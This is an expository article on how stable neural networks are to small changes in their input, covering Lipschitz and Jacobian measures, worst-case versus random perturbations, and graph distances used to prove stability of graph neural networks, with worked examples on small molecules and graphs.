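# Stability of neural networks to small input changes and its link to performance on unseen data

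## What does it mean for a neural network to be stable to small changes in its input?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns a list of numbers that describes an object, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another list, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. The network is stable if its output changes only a little when its input changes slightly but still describes the same thing. An accurate network can still be unstable. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that, in the leading image networks of that period, a one-pixel change to a photograph could alter the most probable label nearly 30% of the time, depending on how the experimenters made the change.

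Stability is useful in itself, since two photos of the same object will differ slightly if the camera moves at all. It may also help explain why only some networks do well on data outside their training set.

The function f(x; θ) represents the network, where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct answer. The training error is the average loss over the training examples. The expected error is the average loss over everything the same source of data could produce. Nobody can compute the expected error exactly, so researchers estimate it with the test error, which is the average loss on examples held back from training.

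The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error. A network that mislabels 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, one that guesses at random does equally badly on old and new data, so its gap is about zero. This assumes that training and test data come from the same source. If they do not, there is a distribution shift, which can by itself raise the test error.

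### Three kinds of small change

A file that describes a molecule lists its atoms in an order that has no chemical meaning, so renumbering the atoms does not change the molecule. A network that predicts the molecule's boiling point should therefore return exactly the same number after renumbering, a property called invariance. If the network returns one number per atom, each number should move with its atom to the new position in the list and otherwise stay the same, a property called equivariance. In both cases, even a small change in the values would be an error.

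Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a tiny turn of the camera by cutting two overlapping crops from one larger picture. The second crop loses one column of pixels on one side and gains a new column on the other. The correct label stays the same, but the images differ, so it is reasonable to let the network's output differ a little too.

There is also a logical reason not to demand identical output. Small distortions add up to large ones. If a network had to give exactly the same output after every small distortion, it would have to give the same output after any chain of them, and a handwritten 4 can bend into a 9 by small steps. *Estimation of FFR in coronary arteries with deep learning* (2024), a work on blood flow in the heart, uses this argument to replace exact invariance with a weaker requirement. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*,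 a standard reference on symmetry in networks, treat the same requirement under the name deformation stability. For a distortion τ of an input x, it reads

‖f(τx) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(τ) · ‖x‖

Here c(τ) measures the size of the distortion and is zero for an exact symmetry such as renumbering, and C is a constant that does not depend on x. The same idea covers distortions of the domain on which the data are defined. For a molecule, these include changes to the bonds as well as to the numbers attached to each atom.

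A network that is exactly invariant to an idealised change can still be unstable to the real one. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, in which the column that drops off one edge reappears at the other. A realistic one-pixel shift could still noticeably change AFC's internal representation for about one image in ten.

Other small changes alter the correct answer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test for networks that score how well a caption fits a photograph. Some edits rephrase the caption without changing its meaning, so the score should hardly change. Others swap a single noun, colour or number, such as changing a red bus to a blue one, and the score should fall, even though this kind of edit may well change fewer letters than rephrasing does. A network that keeps its old answer after the correct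 one has changed is over-robust, which is also a fault.

Whether a network's answer should stay the same when its input changes depends on the question as well as on the input. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) rotated pictures by 30 degrees before asking a model about them. The rotation cannot affect whether there is an elephant in the picture, but it might affect whether the ball on the left is blue.

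### Measuring the change in the output

Judging whether a change is small requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The most common is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three pixels change by 1, 2 and 2, the Euclidean norm of the change is 3. Work on deliberate attacks often uses the maximum norm instead, which is the size of the largest single change, here 2.

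The Lipschitz constant compares the two sizes. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, defines it as

K = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all pairs of different inputs u and v

where "sup" means the smallest number that no pair exceeds. If K is 5, then moving the input by 0.1 can never move the output by more than 0.5.

K depends on where a function changes fastest, even if that is a small part of its input range. For example, suppose f is 0 for inputs from 0 to 0.50, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.51, and stays at 1 up to the input 1. Between 0.50 and 0.51 the output changes a hundred times as much as the input, so K is 100. Yet an input of 0.2 or 0.8 can move by 0.1 in either direction without changing the output. The function g(x) = 2x on the same interval has a K of only 2, but any change to its input changes the output.

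Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant and still change in a controlled way. The square root is one. Moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output by 0.01, a ratio of 100; moving it from 0 to 0.000001 gives a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio keeps growing as the step shrinks. But the difference between two square roots never exceeds the square root of the difference between the inputs. This is a case of Hölder continuity:

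‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ C · ‖u − v‖^α, with α between 0 and 1

For the square root, C is 1 and α is ½. This guarantee is weaker than a Lipschitz one, because the input change must be a hundred times smaller to make the bound on the output change ten times smaller. When α is 1, the two definitions are the same.

The Jacobian norm measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to very small changes around a given input. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) use the network's class probabilities as outputs and compute the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They then average this norm over test images, which doesn't require the correct labels.

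They chose this norm because it measures the typical response to a small change in a random direction. Suppose every input number receives independent random noise with mean zero and variance ε. When the noise is small, the output changes by about J times the noise. The products of noise in two different inputs average to zero because the noises are independent, so the square of the output change, averaged over many draws, is about ε times the squared Frobenius norm of J.

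In one dimension the Jacobian is the slope. The slope of f is 0 on 99% of the interval and 100 on the remaining 1%, so its average is 1, while the slope of g is 2 everywhere. This makes f more stable by average Jacobian norm, but g is more stable by Lipschitz constant, which is 100 for f and 2 for g. It is also more stable if we average the *squared* slope, which gives 100 for f and 4 for g.

Luo notes that the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the greatest gradient norm at any input. This includes inputs that look like television static, which no user would supply. Novak and colleagues illustrate why the region of inputs matters by comparing the functions x³ sin x and x. The first looks far more complicated and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all real numbers. Between −0.01 and 0.01, though, it is almost flat, and its value never exceeds about 0.00000001.

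### The worst change and the typical change

A worst-case perturbation is found by deliberate search. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines it for a classifier as the smallest change to an input that alters the label. Its size is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where two labels tie for the highest score.

Fawzi and colleagues then asked how much larger random noise has to be to have the same effect. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r. In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a step in a random direction leads towards the boundary, so crossing it takes a random step of √d · r, up to a constant factor. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which makes √d about 388. They proved that the relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough,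 and found that it fitted the deep networks they measured.

This is why a network can withstand heavy random noise but fail under a change too small to see. If an attacker can search for the worst direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions available, a change ten times the minimum is enough to make the network fail.

Networks are also less stable to the worst ordinary camera shift than to a typical one. For each of 1,000 photographs, Shifman and Weiss checked which of 1,300 other images of the same class a network places closest to it, and whether a one-pixel shift changes the result. They tested both a random shift and the most damaging shift available. Of the networks in the table below, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 learned from very large image collections, while ResNet50 and ConvNext-L are more conventional image classifiers.

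| Network | Choice unchanged, random one-pixel shift | Choice unchanged, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| ConvNext-L | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| AFC | 96.5% | 89.8% |

The final label is more stable than the representation it is computed from. For DINOv2, the label stayed the same 97.6% of the time under a random one-pixel shift and 93.5% of the time under the worst-case one-pixel shift.

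Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. They shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. About 8% of the individual shifts changed the model's answer, but 19% of the images had at least one shift that did. The model therefore looks more stable if only the first figure is reported.

The networks in the table come in the same order in both columns, perhaps because both columns concern the same few shifts. Rankings can differ when the worst case is measured on one family of changes and the typical case on another. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training images include worst-case changes. Under a strong attack that could alter each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels,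 an adversarially trained ResNet50 still labelled 34.1% of images correctly, and ordinary networks did worse. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of everyday corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, the ordinary ResNet50 did better, scoring 23.3 against 15.3 for the adversarially trained one (higher is better).

Part of that reversal reflects the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images (66.1% against 75.9%) rather than its stability. The ImageNet-C score counts all wrong answers, including those the corruption did not cause.

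*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the norm of the noise fixed and varying only its frequency. High-frequency noise changes sharply from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency noise changes gradually across the image, like fog. Adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency noise and less robust to low-frequency noise. Which of two networks is more stable can therefore depend on the kind of change, even when the changes are the same size, so a claim that one network is "more stable" is incomplete without specifying the changes.

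### Algorithmic stability and sensitivity to the weights

In machine learning, "stability" can also refer to algorithmic stability, a property of the training procedure. It describes how much the trained network changes when one example in the training set is replaced and training is repeated. If no single replacement can change the loss on any example by more than a small amount, the procedure is uniformly stable, and a theorem bounds the generalisation gap.

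Paper titles do not always make clear whether "stability" refers to changes in a trained network's input or changes in its training data. Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain algorithmic stability as "how the learning function changes with small changes in the input data". Here "input data" means the training set, as their experiment confirms. They took three networks of scientific papers linked by citations, altered one training example, and trained two copies of a graph network from identical starting weights, one on the original data and one on the altered data. After each pass through the data, they measured the distance between the two sets of weights. They did not perturb the input of a trained network and measure the change in its output. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional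 Networks*, extend the analysis to networks with many layers and use "stability" in the same sense.

Stability to input changes and algorithmic stability do not imply each other. A training procedure that always returns the same very steep function, whatever its data, is perfectly stable in the algorithmic sense because replacing a training example changes nothing, yet that function is highly sensitive to its input. Another procedure might return either the constant function 0 or the constant function 1, depending on the first training example. Neither function's output changes with its input, but replacing that example can change which function the procedure returns.

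Sensitivity to the weights is a separate property. It is how much the output, or the loss, changes when θ changes slightly and x stays fixed. For the one-weight network f(x) = wx, the derivative with respect to the input is w and the derivative with respect to the weight is x, so at w = 0.1 and x = 50 the output responds weakly to the input and strongly to the weight. Novak and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two kinds of sensitivity because a lot of earlier work had linked generalisation to how sharply the loss curves as the weights change.

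### Graphs and one step of a graph network

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For example, ethanol without its hydrogen atoms is a path of three nodes: an end carbon (node 1), a middle carbon (node 2) and an oxygen (node 3). The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, so its rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The degree of a node is its number of edges, so the degrees here are 1, 2 and 1. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of the degrees. The rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

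An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that the matrix merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For this path the Laplacian has three:

- (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0
- (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 3

Eigenvectors that vary more along the edges have larger eigenvalues. On a path, the first eigenvector is constant, the next slopes from one end to the other, and the last reverses direction at every node. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues thus give a coarse picture of a graph's shape.

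A graph neural network (GNN) computes on such a structure, usually by message passing, in which each node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. Verma and Zhang write one layer as σ(g(L)XΘ), where X holds the nodes' numbers, Θ holds the weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and g(L) is the graph filter, a matrix that determines what each node receives from the others. One common filter is A plus the identity matrix, which adds each node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values.

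If each atom is represented by its atomic number, 6 for carbon and 8 for oxygen, then X is (6, 6, 8). The filter turns this into 6 + 6 = 12 for the end carbon, 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 for the middle carbon and 6 + 8 = 14 for the oxygen. With a single weight of 0.1 and a σ that leaves positive numbers unchanged, the layer outputs (1.2, 2.0, 1.4). The sum of these values is 4.6 for the whole molecule.

If we list the middle carbon first, then the end carbon, then the oxygen, the features are still (6, 6, 8), but the rows of the adjacency matrix become (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The layer outputs (2.0, 1.2, 1.4), the same value for each atom as before, in the new order, and the total is still 4.6. For any weights, reordering the atoms reorders the layer's outputs in the same way (equivariance) and leaves their sum unchanged (invariance).

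Breaking the bond between the middle carbon and the oxygen changes the outputs to 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8, and lowers the total to 3.2. Whether that is a large response depends on how much the graph changed, which comparing adjacency matrices directly measures poorly. The two matrices for the intact molecule describe the same graph, yet the Euclidean norm of the difference in their entries is 2. Breaking the bond changes the original matrix by only about 1.4. A usable distance between graphs must therefore discount the numbering by first finding the relabelling that brings the two graphs closest together.

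## How is stability defined when the input is a graph?

A graph with 20 nodes and no symmetries has 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) adjacency matrices, one for each way of numbering its nodes. Comparing adjacency matrices entry by entry is therefore misleading. In the ethanol example, renumbering the atoms changed the matrix more than breaking a bond did.

Renumbering the three-node path from that example so that the middle node comes first changes its adjacency matrix by 2 in Frobenius norm. Joining the two ends of the original path, nodes 1 and 3, turns it into a triangle but changes the matrix by only √2, or about 1.41.

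The relabelling that brings two graphs closest together is their matching. A relabelling turns a matrix A into PAPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0 elsewhere. The matched distance is

d(G, H) = min over P of ‖A_G − P A_H Pᵀ‖_F

The renumbered path is now at distance 0 from the original. The triangle stays at 1.41, because no relabelling gives the path a third edge. Grohe (2024) points out in *Some Thoughts on Graph Similarity* that the square of this distance is twice the edit distance, the number of edges that one must add or remove to turn one graph into the other.

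### Total change and concentrated change

The Frobenius norm adds up all the edits, wherever they are. The spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, depends on how concentrated the edits are. Suppose two graphs on 100 nodes differ in 50 edges, no two of which share a node, and another two graphs differ in only 10 edges, all of which meet at one node. Suppose also that relabelling the nodes can't bring either pair closer. The second pair is then closer in Frobenius distance (4.5 against 10), but the first is closer in spectral distance (1 against 3.2). Gervens and Grohe (2022), in *Graph Similarity Based on Matrix Norms*, describe the Frobenius norm as a global measure of mismatch and the spectral norm as a local one, and think the choice between them should depend on the application.

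Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, use the spectral norm. They treat a graph as an operator that acts on a signal x, a list with one number per node, and define the operator distance modulo permutation as

‖Φ − Φ̂‖_P = min over P of max over ‖x‖ = 1 of ‖PᵀΦ(x) − Φ̂(Pᵀx)‖

Φ can be a matrix or a whole network, so the same formula measures the distance between two graphs and the distance between the outputs when one network runs on each. The network is stable if the output distance is at most a constant times the graph distance, plus a term that becomes negligible for small changes. The formula takes the maximum over all signals of length 1, but it uses the same signal on both graphs, so the definition does not cover cases where the node features also change.

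### Matching structure and features together

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant and Stable Positional Encoding for More Powerful Graph Neural Networks*, include the features in the matching. They describe the structure by the normalised Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), in which the entry for each edge is divided by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees. Their distance is

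d(G₁, G₂) = min over P of ( ‖L₁ − P L₂ Pᵀ‖_F + ‖X₁ − P X₂‖_F )

Ethanol and dimethyl ether show what the second term does. Without hydrogen, both molecules are three-node paths with two carbons and one oxygen, but the oxygen is at the end in ethanol and in the middle in the ether. If we ignore the features, the distance between them is 0. With atomic numbers as features, lining up the two paths puts a carbon opposite an oxygen twice, which gives a distance of √8, or 2.83. Lining up the atoms by element instead leaves one bond in the wrong place, which gives 1.41. This is the smaller value, so the matching pairs the atoms by element.

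This result depends on the units. If the features are 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 6 and 8, lining up the paths leaves a difference of only 0.28, and the matching switches. The definition does not specify how to weigh a change of feature against a change of edge, so anyone who uses this distance has to decide.

Let P* be the permutation that attains the minimum. Wang and colleagues call a layer g stable if there is a constant C such that, for any two graphs,

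‖g(A₁, X₁) − P* g(A₂, X₂)‖_F ≤ C · d(G₁, G₂)

The inputs alone determine P*. This makes the condition stricter than one that allows a separate relabelling of the outputs, because a layer that puts the right values on the wrong nodes violates the stricter condition.

Stability in this sense implies permutation equivariance, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If A₁ = P A₂ Pᵀ and X₁ = P X₂ for some P, then P is a perfect matching and d(G₁, G₂) = 0.
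2. The inequality then forces g(P A₂ Pᵀ, P X₂) = P g(A₂, X₂), which is the definition of equivariance.

The converse is false, since a layer can be equivariant without being stable. Suppose edges carry weights, and a layer gives every node the value 1 if the graph is connected and 0 if it is not. Renumbering the nodes does not change whether the graph is connected, so the layer is equivariant. But a three-node path with edge weights 1 and 0.001 is connected, and setting the smaller weight to 0 disconnects it. The adjacency matrices differ by 0.0014 and the outputs by √3, a ratio of more than 1,200. The ratio grows without limit as the smaller weight shrinks, so no constant C bounds it.

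On unweighted graphs of a fixed size, the same layer meets the definition. Two different graphs are at least √2 apart in matched Frobenius distance, and the outputs for n nodes differ by at most √n, so C = √(n/2) is enough. For 1,000 nodes, that is about 22. If the features stay fixed, every equivariant function of such graphs is stable for some C, because there are only finitely many graphs. The definition excludes functions only when weights or features vary continuously, when one constant has to work for graphs of every size, or when C has to be small.

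### Versions for positional encodings and for noisy features

Many graph networks receive a positional encoding, extra numbers that tell each node where it sits in the graph. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, call an encoding PE stable if there are positive constants C and c such that, for any two Laplacians L and L′,

‖PE(L) − P* PE(L′)‖_F ≤ C · ‖L − P* L′ P*ᵀ‖_F^c

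P* matches only the Laplacians, since the encoding does not use the node features. The main difference from the definition for layers is the exponent c. The condition is Lipschitz when c = 1 and the weaker Hölder condition when c is below 1. Huang and colleagues need the weaker condition because the bound for their encoding contains a square root, which dominates when the change is small. By the same argument as before, a stable encoding is permutation equivariant.

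It can also be useful to separate changes to the graph from changes to the features. In a team of robots, for example, the communication links may be known exactly while the sensor readings are noisy. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, give each kind of change its own constant:

- ‖Φ(x; S) − Φ(x; S′)‖ ≤ C₁ · d(S, S′) for changes to the graph matrix S
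- ‖Φ(x; S) − Φ(x′; S)‖ ≤ C₂ · ‖x − x′‖ for changes to the node features x

One constant can be small while the other is large or does not exist. The layer that outputs whether a graph is connected ignores the features, so its C₂ is 0, but with weighted edges it has no finite C₁. A layer that ignores the edges and multiplies every feature by 1,000 has a C₁ of 0 and a C₂ of 1,000. The inequalities compare outputs node by node without first matching the nodes of the two graphs, which makes sense for robots with known identities but not for two molecules from different files.

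A linear graph filter multiplies the part of the signal along each eigenvector by h(λ), the filter's frequency response at the corresponding eigenvalue λ. Arghal and colleagues prove that the smallest possible C₂ for a single such filter is the largest absolute value of h(λ) over the graph's eigenvalues. For example, the filter A + I, where A is the adjacency matrix, has h(λ) = 1 + λ. On a three-node path, the eigenvalues of A are −√2, 0 and √2, so the smallest possible C₂ is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

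### Absolute and relative changes to the edges

Gama and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure a change to a graph with weighted edges. The first, the absolute perturbation, is the difference between the two graphs' matrices after their nodes are matched, and its size is the spectral norm of that difference. This size does not depend on the original weights of the altered edges. On a path with edge weights 100 and 0.1, an absolute change of size 1 can raise the first weight to 101, an increase of only 1%, or the second to 1.1, an elevenfold increase. Dividing by the norm of the whole matrix does not solve the problem, because the strong edge determines that norm, and a large proportional change to the weak edge still counts as small.

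The relative perturbation is a matrix E that satisfies

PᵀŜP = S + ES + SE

where S and Ŝ are the matrices of the two graphs. The size of the change is the smallest possible ‖E‖. If E is 0.005 times the identity, every weight rises by 1%, and the size is 0.005 whatever the weights are. More generally, a diagonal E with entries e₁, e₂ and so on multiplies the weight between nodes i and j by 1 + eᵢ + eⱼ, so strong edges change by more than weak ones.

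Gama and colleagues consider the relative model the more sensible of the two. It fits measurement error in the weights well but is awkward for new edges. A diagonal E of size 0.5, with entries −½, ½ and −½, turns the triangle into the path by removing the edge 1–3 and leaving the other two unchanged. No E turns the path into the triangle. If A is the path's adjacency matrix and x = (1, 0, −1), then Ax = 0, so xᵀ(A + EA + AE)x is 0 for every E, whereas the triangle's matrix gives −2. The measure is therefore not symmetric, and Gama and colleagues call it a dissimilarity rather than a distance.

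The two models also favour different filters. For absolute changes, the condition on the frequency response is

|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C · |λ₂ − λ₁|

For relative changes, Gama and colleagues divide the right-hand side of the absolute condition by the midpoint of λ₁ and λ₂, so h may vary quickly near zero but has to flatten out at large eigenvalues. For a Laplacian with eigenvalues between 0 and 100, the smallest C that works for the filter h(λ) = e^(−100λ) is 100 under the absolute condition and 0.5 under the relative one. For h(λ) = sin λ, it is 1 under the absolute condition and about 97 under the relative one.

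### The cost of exact matching

Every matched distance contains a minimum over all relabellings, and finding that minimum is hard. *Graph Similarity and Approximate Isomorphism* (2018) proves that computing the matched Frobenius distance is NP-hard even when both graphs are trees, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For the spectral norm and related norms, Gervens and Grohe proved that just approximating the distance to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard, even for trees in which no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours.

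The difficulty of computing this distance is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to know how far a new molecule is from the ones in a training set. It matters little in an experiment that deletes known edges, because the original numbering is one of the candidate relabellings and so gives an upper bound on the distance. Stability theorems also remain valid, since they only require the distance to exist.

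Exact matching also separates some graphs for which a message-passing network gives the same output. One example is a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles, with the same feature on every node. Each of the six nodes has two neighbours in both graphs, so every round of message passing produces the same values and the network's outputs are identical. The matched Frobenius distance between the graphs is 2.83, because turning one into the other takes four edge edits.

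### The Tree Mover's Distance

Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, match computation trees instead of nodes. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, the node's neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on. The same node can appear more than once. A tree with L + 1 levels contains everything that can reach the root in L rounds of message passing.

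The distance between two trees a and b is recursive:

TD(a, b) = ‖x_a − x_b‖ + w · OT(subtrees of a, subtrees of b)

The first term compares the features of the two roots. OT stands for optimal transport, which here means the smallest total TD over all one-to-one pairings of the subtrees. The weight w sets how much the lower levels count and may vary by level. If one root has fewer subtrees than the other, blank trees, each a single node with feature 0, make up the difference. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total TD over all one-to-one pairings of their nodes' trees, again with blank trees added if one graph has fewer nodes.

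With every feature equal to 1, two-level trees and w = 1, the distance between the path and the triangle is 2. Each node of the triangle has a tree with two branches. The middle node of the path does too, so matching it to a triangle node adds 0. Each end node of the path has a tree with only one branch, so the other branch of the matching triangle tree is paired with a blank tree, which adds 1 for each end. The hexagon and the two triangles are at distance 0 at any depth, because all their trees are the same.

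Chuang and Jegelka proved that message-passing networks are Lipschitz in this distance. Their main theorem concerns the graph isomorphism network (GIN), in which each layer adds a node's numbers to the sum of its neighbours' and applies a learned function. After L layers, the network sums over the nodes and applies one more function to produce an output h. If K₁ to K_(L+1) are the Lipschitz constants of these functions, then

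|h(G) − h(H)| ≤ K₁ · K₂ · … · K_(L+1) · TMD(G, H)

where the trees have L + 1 levels. The proof starts from a pairing of the two graphs' nodes and bounds the difference between the two sums by the sum of the differences within pairs. It then does the same for the neighbours of each pair, one layer further down, and each layer contributes its factor K.

The TMD's weights come from Pascal's triangle. If the learned functions are the identity, two layers apply the filter (I + A)² = I + 2A + A², so a neighbour counts twice and the node at the end of each two-step walk counts once. The TMD reproduces these counts with a weight of 2 at the top level and ½ at the next, which gives two-step walks a weight of 2 × ½ = 1.

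The path and the triangle show that the bound can be exact. With one layer and functions that return their input unchanged, every K is 1. The path's nodes receive 2, 3 and 2, which total 7, and the triangle's nodes receive 3 each, which total 9. The outputs therefore differ by 2, which equals the distance calculated above. With two layers, the totals are 17 and 27, so the outputs differ by 10, and the distance with its new weights is also 10.

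The functions in trained networks are not linear, so the bound is usually looser. Chuang and Jegelka tested whether the TMD still tracks differences in output by training GINs of several depths on MUTAG, a collection of small molecules, and comparing random pairs of graphs. The difference in output correlated strongly with the TMD and much less with an older distance that averages each node's neighbourhood before comparing graphs.

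Computing the TMD exactly takes polynomial time but is not especially fast. Chuang and Jegelka report an average of 0.34 seconds per pair for molecules of about 30 nodes and 32 seconds per pair for protein graphs of about 284 nodes. At 32 seconds per pair, comparing 1,000 graphs with one another would take about six months on one processor.

### Graphons and the cut distance

Some theorems about errors on new data require that, for any given radius, a finite number of balls of that radius cover the whole space of graphs. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) therefore looks for a distance under which message-passing networks are Lipschitz and the space of graphs is compact, which guarantees such a cover. The tree mover's distance (TMD) meets only the first condition.

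The cut distance meets both, for networks of a certain kind. It treats a graph as a graphon, a function W(x, y) on the unit square that gives the strength of the connection between points x and y. To turn a graph with n nodes into a graphon, one divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces, one per node, and copies the adjacency matrix onto the resulting grid. The size of a difference between two graphons is its cut norm:

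‖W‖_□ = sup over sets A and B of |∫ over A × B of W(x, y) dx dy|

The cut norm is the largest difference between two graphs in the amount of connection between any two groups of nodes. The cut distance is the smallest cut norm that can be achieved by rearranging the interval that represents the nodes, plus a similar term for the node features.

The cut norm lets scattered differences between two graphs cancel. Grohe compares two large random graphs in which a coin toss decides every edge. They are alike in almost every overall property, yet their edit distance grows in proportion to n², where n is the number of nodes, as fast as the number of edges. The cut norm takes the largest difference between the graphs in the number of edges connecting any two groups of nodes. This grows no faster than n^1.5, so after division by n² it tends to zero.

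Rauchwerger and Levie (2026), in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, prove that message-passing networks are Lipschitz in the cut distance if their features are bounded, their learned functions are Lipschitz and each node divides the sum of its incoming messages by the total number of nodes. The division matters most for sparse graphs. A ring of 1,000 nodes has a cut distance of only 0.002 from a graph with no edges. If every feature is 1, then without the division the filter A + I gives each node 3 on the ring and 1 on the empty graph, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1,000, and it grows with the size of the ring. With the division, the values are 1.002 and 1, so the network is stable but the edges barely affect its output.

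Molecules and road maps are sparse in this sense, and recent work has looked for distances that suit such graphs better. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves a Lipschitz bound in the action metric, which compares graphs by how they act on signals. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) constructs a separate distance for each way of combining messages, one for normalised sums and another for means. For graphs at different resolutions, *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) bounds the change in output by the difference between the graphs' heat kernels. These are the matrices e^(−tL), which describe how heat would spread along the edges in time t.

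In *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024) combine computation trees with graphons to define the DIDM (distributions of iterated degree measures) mover's distance. Under this distance, the space of graphs is compact and networks with normalised sums are Lipschitz. They also prove the converse that two graphs are close if all such networks with a suitably bounded Lipschitz constant give them similar outputs. The cut distance has no such converse because it separates the hexagon from the two triangles, which message passing does not distinguish.

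### One network under several distances

The table compares the distances on the two small examples, with every feature equal to 1. The TMD uses two-level trees with w = 1, and the DIDM distance uses one round of message passing.

| Distance | Path to triangle | Hexagon to two triangles | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Frobenius | 1.41 | 2.83 | NP-hard, even for trees |
| Matched spectral | 1 | above 0 | NP-hard even to approximate closely |
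| Tree Mover's Distance | 2 | 0 | polynomial time |
| Cut distance | 0.22 | above 0 | NP-hard in its finite-graph form |
| DIDM mover's distance | 0.22 | 0 | about L · N⁵ · log N steps |

Gervens and Grohe proved that the cut distance is hard to compute even when the alignment of the nodes is known. In the last row, L is the number of rounds and N is the size of the larger graph.

The same network can be stable under one of these distances and unstable under another. In a star graph, k outer nodes all connect to one hub, and deleting one edge always moves the graph by 1.41 in matched Frobenius distance. In the two-layer GIN whose learned functions return their inputs unchanged, that deletion changes the output by 2k + 4, which is 8 when k is 2 and 204 when k is 100. No single constant bounds the ratio of output change to distance for all stars, so the network is unstable under that distance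 unless the number of neighbours per node is limited.

Under the Tree Mover's Distance, the same network has a stability constant of 1, because deleting the edge also moves the graph by 2k + 4. Every outer node's tree passes through the hub, so all of those trees change. The output is as sensitive to the missing edge as before, but this sensitivity is now reflected in the distance instead of the constant. Two networks' stability constants can therefore be compared only if both use the same distance, with the same tree depth and weights.

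## Which graph networks stay stable when edges change?

Most stability theorems for graph networks start from the graph filter, the linear part of a layer. Gama and colleagues write a filter as a polynomial in the graph's matrix S, which can be the adjacency matrix or the Laplacian:

H(S) = h₀I + h₁S + h₂S² + …

The product Sx combines the values of neighbouring nodes, S²x reaches nodes two steps away, and so on. Training sets the coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂ and the rest. They do not depend on the graph, so the same filter can run on any graph.

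### How a changed graph changes a filter

If v is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, then Sv = λv and S²v = λ²v, so

H(S)v = (h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …)v = h(λ)v

The function h is the filter's frequency response. Since S is symmetric, any signal is a sum of eigenvectors of S, so the values of h at the eigenvalues of S determine what the filter does to every signal.

The Laplacian L of the ethanol path has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The filter I − L/4 has the response 1 − λ/4. The atomic numbers (6, 6, 8) split into 20/3 times (1, 1, 1), −1 times (1, 0, −1) and 1/3 times (1, −2, 1). The filter multiplies these parts by 1, 0.75 and 0.25, giving (6, 6.5, 7.5), a slightly smoother version of the input.

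If both edge weights rise by 10%, the eigenvectors stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 0, 1.1 and 3.3. The function h has not changed, but its values at the new eigenvalues are 1, 0.725 and 0.175, so the output becomes (6, 6.55, 7.45). If the two weights had changed by different proportions, the eigenvectors would have changed too, and the signal would have split differently among them.

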